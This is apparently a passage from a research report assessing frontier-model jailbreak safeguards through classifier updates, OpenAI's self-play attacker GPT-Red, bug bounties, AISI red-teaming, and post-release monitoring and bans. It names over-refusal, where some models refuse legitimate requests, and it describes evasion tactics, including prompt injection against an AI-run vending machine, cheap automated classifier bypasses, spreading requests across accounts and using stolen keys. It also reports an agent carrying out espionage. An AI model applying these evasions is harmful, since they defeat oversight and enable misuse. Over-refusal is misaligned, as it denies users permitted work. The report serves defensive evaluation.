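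Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an August update to the biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, sought comments from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The update mostly benefited students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

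An 85% cut in fallbacks is a good result only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is much less precise than the 85% figure. The speed of the change supports the 2025 study's claim that a developer can change what a classifier blocks by editing written rules. Anthropic also reduced blocks on defensive coding in Fable 5.1.

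### Training against an automated attacker

Classifiers can block a model's answer, but they don't make the model less likely to produce it. Developers therefore also train models on examples of attacks, which people can't write quickly enough. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company built to generate these examples by attacking its other models.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time. Each exercise specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the text of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, receives the response and tries again. Training rewards GPT-Red for causing the specified failure and rewards the defenders for resisting. The defenders must also complete their original task, because otherwise they could score well by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, familiar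 attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, so the company keeps it for internal use. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could apply what it had learned beyond its training exercises by giving it new scenarios in which people had already tried to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the people. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that skilled people still did better than automated attacks, so automated attacks may have overtaken people quickly. But OpenAI's comparison used a copy of the original test and only one model. In a more practical trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending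 machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It got an expensive item reduced to $0.50 and another customer's order cancelled.

Training on such attacks worked well against attacks of the same kind. One family of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In test settings kept out of training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override its instructions directly. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its normal abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

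Nearly all of these results concern prompt injection, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggest that the improvement did not carry over very far to jailbreaks.

### What Astra's refusal rate measures

When OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%, it was using a fixed set of prompts. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written them specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The tests covered the model alone, without classifiers, account checks or bans. OpenAI ran similar tests for biology:

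| Jailbreak test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are cheaper models that followed Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI chose the biology prompts because they were good at defeating earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores therefore don't mean that it would have helped nine out of ten people who asked about dangerous viruses. The choice of prompts also favours Astra, which would presumably score lower, perhaps much lower, on prompts written specifically to defeat it.

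A model might also do well because it had trained on attacks very similar to those in the test. To check for this, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, which supplied no training data, write half of the prompts in each set. Astra refused an average of 91.5% of the cyber prompts, so even if it refused every one from the familiar attackers, it must have refused about 83% of those from the held-out attacker. Its training therefore carried over to attacks it had not trained on, at least when OpenAI built the attacker.

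### Surviving every attempt

OpenAI's other jailbreak test takes persistence into account. It uses attackers that hold a conversation with the model, respond to its answers and change their approach. None of these attackers were used in training, and they differed considerably from those that were. OpenAI gives each attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them.

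Two models that each refuse 90% of attempts can score very differently on this measure. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of failing on any given attempt, whatever the request, while the second always refuses nine requests in ten and always answers the tenth. If each request is tried 20 times independently, the first model refuses every attempt for only about 12% of requests (0.9²⁰), while the second still does so for 90%. A developer would also fix them differently, by training the second model on the particular subjects where it fails and making the first more reliable on all subjects.

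OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test. This result is stronger evidence than the 91.5% figure because the attackers could adapt and the model got no credit for partial success. A related test of prompt injection shows that a model can remain vulnerable even after specialised training. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

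A real campaign may make far more attempts than the budget allows, or use a method that none of OpenAI's attackers thought of.

### What stronger refusals cost

As Astra improved at handling harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of severe requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. The share of harmless requests refused also doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI, found a similar pattern with the safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

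The same trade-off is sharper in security work. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw was real, down from 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders often need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so those without trusted access are slightly worse off than before.

Across OpenAI's broader safety tests, Astra was both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than the GPT-5.6 models, so it did not become more cautious about everything. GPT-6 Luna beat the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cyber jailbreaks by nearly eight percentage points, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. Comparing models by refusal rate alone could make that tendency look like better security.

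A new model version can also stop refusing requests that an earlier version refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. Pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

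The classifiers would therefore have made up for the model's failures if OpenAI had released the early version, at least on these requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together, and that seems to have worked here. The perfect score after the repair is harder to interpret. SecureBio had preliminary findings on 30 October and received the updated version on 6 November. A week is long enough to fix a general fault, or to train a model to refuse one recognisable kind of request.

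### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The GPT-6.2 case shows that fixed tests are best suited to comparing versions of a model. Because the requests stayed the same, SecureBio could see that a newer model had lost a protection that an older one had. A developer can easily run such a test on every new version and compare the results. A failure reveals a prompt that an attacker can use, but a pass shows only that the model resisted the prompts in the test, and an attacker can write others.

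OpenAI's own testing of Astra shows that a fixed set of tests can miss jailbreaks. The company first tried previously known jailbreaks on the model with its safeguards running and found no significant loss of protection. It then tried systematic variations of established attacks, none of which produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Finally, it searched for new methods and found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits.

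An outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful cyber requests, both plainly worded and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But within three days of the release, the US government knew of a method that Amazon researchers had found to get past the safeguards, though only for a borderline task.

OpenAI's search also shows how hard it is to estimate a campaign's cost from a laboratory result. One measured part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a powerful AI chip just to run the model under attack. An outsider would have to pay for that computing and would risk a ban at every stage. OpenAI's attackers also learned more from each attempt than an outsider would, because they could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed. The search found jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix, but an outsider might have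 needed much more effort to find the same ones, or might have found an easier one that OpenAI missed.

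## What expert red teams and bug bounties have found

Developers also hire skilled people to attack their safeguards and run bug bounties, which offer payment to outsiders who report flaws. Some give government institutes access to test the safeguards too. These testers can spend days on a problem and change their approach after each failure, as attackers in a real campaign would.

### The bounty and outside tests for Fable 5

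At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that people had spent over 1,000 hours on a public bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, participants were attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar activation probe. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. That is an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many must have been quick tries. Two attempts produced narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses.

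A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic acknowledges that the competition was short and that its identity checks limited participation. In both competitions, participants had no direct software access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which ordinary attackers can often do.

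Anthropic built most of its cyber tests around tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. If testers couldn't get a newer model to do such a task, the safeguards were probably the reason, since the model was capable enough.

AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got answers to single harmful questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The team could not yet reliably get the model to complete a long task, and was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

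AISI warned against treating the time it took as a measure of how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models. The testing window was short, and the team had to adapt its methods to a kind of long task it had not attacked before. Some of the two days probably went into work that AISI could reuse, which would make its next attempt faster. But the team had not yet achieved the result that would matter most to a real attacker, and nobody knew how much longer that would take.

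In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is more specific than the aim in its launch announcement. But AISI's result doesn't settle whether Fable 5 met this standard, because Anthropic did not say whether answers to single questions would count as a failure or whether only a universal jailbreak would.

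Three testing companies ran most of their attacks on Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs found one approach that got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Its testers had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards, and Anthropic's later changes delayed them by five days but did not stop the approach from working. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from the model and failed. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

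Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. It could make up to 400 requests per task and start again after a block. Against models with their usual safeguards, it got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual use.

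0DIN, which sells a jailbreak scanner, reported a similar improvement when it tried a catalogue of known attacks. It counted 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the model's suspension in June cut the test short.

### Eleven candidate breaks in Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised its automated attacker's tasks, replaced the model that checked for cheating and ran the test eight times on each model. The tasks covered ransomware, data theft, exploiting known flaws, controlling hacked machines and self-replication. The attacker still had 400 calls per task, and a program checked whether it had achieved the goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the new model as about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks had changed, Anthropic also ran the new test on the older models, and the June figure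 of 5% can no longer be fairly compared with the new results.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. The testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that none of the 11 sessions broke its rules. In one, the model found and repaired a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, each answer the testers obtained was permissible, such as a fix, an explanation or a small general-purpose program. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a less capable model supplied the critical parts.

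Trajectory Labs broke Fable 5.1 eleven times, four times or not at all, depending on the definition. Anthropic's reading is reasonable if the question is whether the classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to. Someone defending a company's network would care more about the four exploits, which resemble Jones and colleagues' experiments with pairs of models.

Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test this. The result is uncertain because the weaker models in Jones and colleagues' experiments did much better with help than alone. All four exploits also required a lot of manual work and were specific to their tasks, so they would be a poor basis for a large campaign.

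Other testers found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts without getting anything it considered usable as a weapon. Gray Swan used its own automated attacker in 24 scenarios, each involving code with a known flaw. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic allows, but never to write a working exploit. The attacker also tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and succeeded with two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

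Anthropic lets any user have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but it had blocked much of that work in Fable 5. Some answers that would have counted as jailbreaks in June were therefore allowed in September.

### An independent study of 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers far more subjects than the developers' tests. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used HackAgent, a program that has one language model attack another. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to fraud, malware and child exploitation. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them found the answer harmful.

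All three Claude models faced an adaptive attack, which responds to the model's refusals, and a one-shot attack, which gets no feedback:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack: success rate | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot attack: success rate | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive attack: success rate among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
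| One-shot attack: success rate among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Cybersecurity requests only, both attacks | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Fable 5 did best overall, but against the adaptive attack this was largely because it returned no answer to nearly half of the attempts. When it did answer, the attack worked almost as often as on Opus 4.8. The models differed much more under the one-shot attack, which worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, even when Franco counted only answered attempts. This suggests that the newer model had lost some protection.

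Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so it is uncertain how much robustness Fable 5.1 had lost. Franco trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. The loss also varied by type of request. The adaptive attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, while the two attacks together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation from Fable 5.1.

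These results fit Anthropic's own tests better than they first appear to. The company concentrated its strongest safeguards on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and both Fable models did very well on cybersecurity. Most of the successful attacks concerned subjects outside those safeguards. The study also counted harmful answers individually, so a high success rate doesn't mean that Franco found a universal jailbreak. The attacks didn't face the account monitoring of a live service, so the results don't show how long a real attacker could keep asking.

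The choice of judges noticeably changed the measured success rate. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported that the strongest attack worked on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. One of those judges approved nearly everything the attacking program flagged as a success, so only one of the other two had to agree. Under the stricter panel, the figure fell to 8.5%.

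Even the new judges differed widely. The strictest confirmed 20% of the flagged answers and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If one vote out of five had been enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would have looked slightly weaker than Fable 5.1. When all five votes were required, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1%, three times the rate against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did best under every voting rule.

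### The effort needed to break a model

AISI has the best available view of the trend because it has tested many developers' models over several years. In December 2025, Davies said his team had needed about ten minutes to break an earlier model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break a later one, a fortyfold increase in effort. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

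Even seven hours is less than one working day for an expert. The true improvement may be larger than the ratio, because the team was also getting better at attacking. Davies calls time a rough measure and expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

The time needed for a jailbreak did not increase for every subject or every company's models. On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. Times also varied across different companies' latest models, from around 30 minutes to five hours.

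The comparison within one model is good evidence for Davies's view that robustness depends more on investment in safeguards than on capability. The model was equally capable in both tests, so capability can't explain why the biological requests, which the developer had put dedicated effort into protecting, took 30 times as long. Davies's comparison across models also supports this view, but it is weaker evidence because it measured capability with a single science test.

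If this is right, developers can't expect the next model to be safer just because it is smarter. They have to add protections for each subject, and may have to do so again for each new version. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 fit that pattern.

Automation may reduce the effort again. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that in February 2026 AISI developed an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that beat safety classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. That falls well short of the "slow and costly" standard developers hope to impose on anyone seeking a universal jailbreak.

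A developer might not notice 660,000 queries spread over 30 days, because they would average about 15 a minute, which is unremarkable for a large business customer. Blocked queries would be easier to notice. Suppose the classifier blocked only 1% of the queries and the developer closed each account after 20 blocks. The attacker would lose 330 accounts, and replacing them at $100 each would cost $33,000, a hundred times the original price. These rates and prices are invented, but the example shows that the method is cheap only if the developer doesn't act on its classifier's blocks.

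Later safeguards also seem to have been harder to beat this way. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply the method to Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the testers got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. An expert may still need to adapt an automated method whenever the target changes.

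### OpenAI's rounds of attack and repair

A single test before release often gives the developer its result too late to do much about it. OpenAI arranged more continuous testing with AISI from May 2025, before and after it released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked prototypes of the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week.

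OpenAI gave AISI's testers much more access than a customer would get. They could see OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse and the private reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and they could use versions of the tested models without some safeguards. OpenAI also switched off its account bans and could disable individual defences, so the testers could find a weakness in one layer without first getting past the others.

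AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining classifiers and to others by changing the product or how the company enforced its rules. Several problems arose because parts of the product had no checks on harmful material going in or out. AISI found these gaps because it tested the whole service as a user would encounter it.

By the end of this period, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI concludes that an ordinary attacker doing the same would probably have attracted attention and eventually lost their account. That is plausible for someone using one account, but AISI didn't have to evade bans, so the exercise did not test how well an attacker could spread the work across many accounts.

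The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on a different danger, that an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent while it was working for an honest user. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It later combined them with another attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testers could make the same mistake with jailbreaks, since a weakness that looks harmless alone may matter once an attacker combines it with others.

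OpenAI has continued to repair its safeguards in response to attacks. For GPT-5.6, it improved protection against universal jailbreaks that it had found through automated testing.

### Why the results disagree

Taken alone, the Fable 5 bounty result could suggest that jailbreaks had almost disappeared, and Franco's study could suggest that they were everywhere. Much of the disagreement comes from how much access the testers had. AISI tested OpenAI's models with inside information and no risk of a ban, so its successes overstate what an outsider could easily do, but a failure under those conditions would have been strong evidence that the safeguards were good. The bounty participants had less access than many paying customers, so their failures are weak evidence that the safeguards were good, and any universal jailbreak they found would have been alarming.

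The time each tester spends also matters, so total hours can mislead. If 1,000 people each spend an hour on a model, most will probably try the same obvious things, and nobody will find an attack that takes an expert a week to develop. The 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 may therefore be more informative than a much larger total from a public competition.

Definitions of a successful jailbreak also differ. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which it describes as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because one that only a few experts could find might not qualify. Under Franco's definition, a single harmful answer about insulting a colleague would count as a success.

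Payment affects both who takes part and what they do. A bounty that pays only for success gives people little reason to keep attacking a very difficult target, so the best-protected models may get the least testing. Anthropic ran into this problem with its private Fable 5 competition and continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep participants interested. A bounty also has to compete with what a criminal or a spy agency would pay for the same discovery.

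The organisations publishing these results have interests of their own. Anthropic hires the testing companies and summarises their findings, and it benefits when a model looks safe enough to sell. 0DIN benefits when jailbreaks look common enough to need a scanner, and Franco's laboratory develops the attack software used in its study. AISI has no product to sell, but it relies on developers' cooperation for the deepest access. These interests don't make the results false, but they make agreement between testers with opposite interests more persuasive. Anthropic and 0DIN both found Fable 5 much harder to break than the Opus models before it.

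### What "none found" can prove

Failing to find a jailbreak does give some information about how long the search is likely to take. Suppose that universal jailbreaks exist and that testers find one after an average of M hours, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

e^(−T/M).

With T = 1,000, this chance is below 5% if M is less than about 334 hours. So 1,000 hours of bounty work without success is fairly good evidence that this kind of tester needs more than 330 hours on average. Five people working full time would put in 330 hours in less than two weeks. For the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 25 hours.

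Assuming a constant chance of success favors the developer, because experts learn as they go. Their hundredth hour is probably more productive than their first, and a campaign that has already run for two months may be close to success. The calculation also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, so it gives no lower limit for a group with better automation or a stolen account with fewer restrictions.

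Narrower jailbreaks may exist even when testers find no universal one. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak method for Fable 5 that was not universal, so it is consistent with the bounty result.

A single successful attack is much easier to interpret because it proves that the tested version had a weakness, whatever access the testers had. The developer can start repairing that weakness, but after the repair knows only that this particular attack no longer works. AISI and OpenAI needed repeated rounds of testing because the next search could always find another attack.

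Test results also become less reliable when the model changes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards made a general release possible. The hours testers spent on Fable 5.1 provide some evidence about those safeguards, but Franco found that an earlier update in the same series had made the model easier to persuade. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper and up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so an automated attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

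The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is also limited. SecureBio tested its biology refusals with a fixed set of requests rather than an open-ended search for new jailbreaks. AISI's Zero Energy runs had the cyber safeguards switched off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the model performs in public use. The runs also do not show how hard it would be to find a jailbreak.

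## Monitoring, bans and patches after release

After a model is released, its developer can watch what real attackers try, close their accounts and repair the safeguards while a campaign is still going on. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of misuse: its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Its own systems don't find everything, and it identified one Russian propaganda operation, in the Central African Republic, after outside investigators tipped it off.

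### Evidence spread over many requests

Some misuse looks harmless in almost every conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Anthropic found that the deception and how the studio made money from it were not visible in any single exchange.

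In another of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian who was building phishing and spying tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. The safeguards were less consistent when the same person later spread the work over smaller sessions.

Monitoring over a longer period helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a detector flags 1% of a harmless user's requests and 10% of an attacker's. One flag proves little, since harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. But if the developer reviews every account with at least six flags in 100 requests, it will review about 94% of the attackers and about one in 1,900 harmless users. These rates are invented, and real users vary more, since a security professional might trigger the detector all day.

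The attacker can get around this rule by splitting the 100 requests among 20 accounts, because an account with five requests can't collect six flags. The developer then has to work out that the 20 accounts belong together. Anthropic looks for links in account metadata and irregular activity, and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so it can close them all at once.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from other conversations. It also runs offline detection, which checks for misuse after the model has answered. Because nobody is waiting for the result, a developer can use slower models and human reviewers for this.

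### Keeping the conversations

To make such connections, Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected businesses whose contracts had let them use Claude with no retention.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. The company deletes conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Whenever a reviewer opens a conversation, the system records this in a log that reviewers can't alter, and eligible organisations can get their own audit logs of such access.

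These limits did not satisfy everyone. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, described safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as "adjacent concepts". A company that trusts Anthropic's staff may still worry that a government could demand the stored conversations, which an access log doesn't prevent.

Stored conversations can help developers find worrying activity, but searching them intrudes on users' privacy. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 biological research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science. To find the few projects that worried it, Anthropic had to examine the work of many scientists who had done nothing dangerous.

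Anthropic's answer to business customers is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Its automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login details, since the bank also wants to stop the thief. It offers less protection if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the attacker.

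Until the scheme is ready, the temporary exemption from retention leaves a bigger gap. By November 2026, Anthropic had extended the exemption to Fable 5.2 for eligible customers' own internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models* page. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers still check all of this traffic and that it can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But those classifiers are worst at catching the campaigns that led Anthropic to retain data.

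### Accounts judged high-risk

OpenAI's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts uses what the company knows about an account to decide how to treat its next request. For high-risk users, OpenAI has also expanded the context that its monitoring systems examine.

The reasoning is the same as for a medical test, where a positive result means more if the patient already has symptoms. In odds form,

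odds after the request = odds before × how many times likelier an attacker is to make it.

Suppose an attacker is 20 times as likely as a harmless user to ask a certain question about a network program. If one ordinary account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the chance that an attacker is asking is only about 0.2%, and refusing to answer would almost always be a mistake. If the question comes from an account rated high-risk, and one in 20 of those accounts belongs to an attacker, the chance is about 51%.

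This only works if the rating describes the person making the request. Attackers who use stolen API keys benefit from the good reputation of the keys' owners. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and Anthropic's records would at first have pointed to the victims. A security researcher with unusual but lawful interests may also wrongly be rated as risky and get more refusals without knowing why.

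Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs that they are reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspected users spares most people from handing over identity documents, but an honest user flagged by mistake has to give up some privacy or lose access.

### From a report to a patch

After a developer bans an attacker, the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it until the developer's rapid response blocks it. That response starts with collecting reports of jailbreaks. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. OpenAI described its own 24/7 rapid-response programme in September.

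Staff then rate the jailbreak's severity, which determines how urgently they act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

Even a patch released the next morning can come too late. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

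For a lasting fix, the developer usually retrains a classifier or the model itself on examples of the new jailbreak. The developer may have only one or two examples, so the main technical question is whether a classifier can learn enough from them.

Peng and colleagues ran the main controlled test of this in 2024. They put GPT-4o and two small downloadable models behind classifiers that checked requests, then attacked them with six published jailbreak methods. They gave the defence a few successful attacks of each kind. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per method to imitate these attacks for other harmful requests, and the researchers compared five ways of using the results.

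Retraining the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests worked best. Given one example of each attack method, this reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers only repeated the original example during training, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did. A defence that needed less computing, in which a language model wrote text patterns to filter out, also did well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones. OpenAI's 2023 update to ChatGPT had shown a similar weakness when Shen and colleagues reworded old prompts.

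The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless requests, but this result probably makes it look better than it is, because the harmless examples used in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. Ordinary users whose requests looked different might have had more of them refused.

The test also made the attacker's job harder than in a real campaign. Peng and colleagues wrote the altered attacks in advance, so nobody studied the patched classifier to find a way around it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design jailbreaks to exploit it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the hardest part in practice. Bug bounties help with this only if honest researchers tend to find the same jailbreaks as criminals.

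In June 2026, Anthropic patched a live model, Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cyber safeguards. The patch, a new classifier, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is comparable to Peng and colleagues' 99.6% for familiar attacks, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle altered versions of the technique.

Anthropic later made its cyber safeguards less disruptive for programmers. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions, partly because the new model is allowed to search for software flaws.

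Each such adjustment can reopen an old jailbreak, and an update can weaken a model's refusals, as happened with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers guard against this with regression tests, which run a collection of past jailbreaks against every new version. OpenAI did this for Astra to make sure its safeguards still covered everything found in earlier rounds of testing.

### Espionage and crime

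The companies' misuse reports show what campaigns look like outside a test. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a state-sponsored espionage operation, which it calls GTG-1002, that had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for much of the work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that people chose the strategy and directed the final theft of data, while Claude explored the victims' networks and decided what to try next.

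Guru and colleagues at Anthropic compared this operation with 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of attackers with medium scores each used about as many. GTG-1002 was dangerous because its software linked the techniques into one largely automatic operation, which a monitoring system that only counted suspicious techniques would have missed. Anthropic is developing ways to detect that pattern and has expanded its classifiers and activation probes to cover techniques common among high-scoring attackers.

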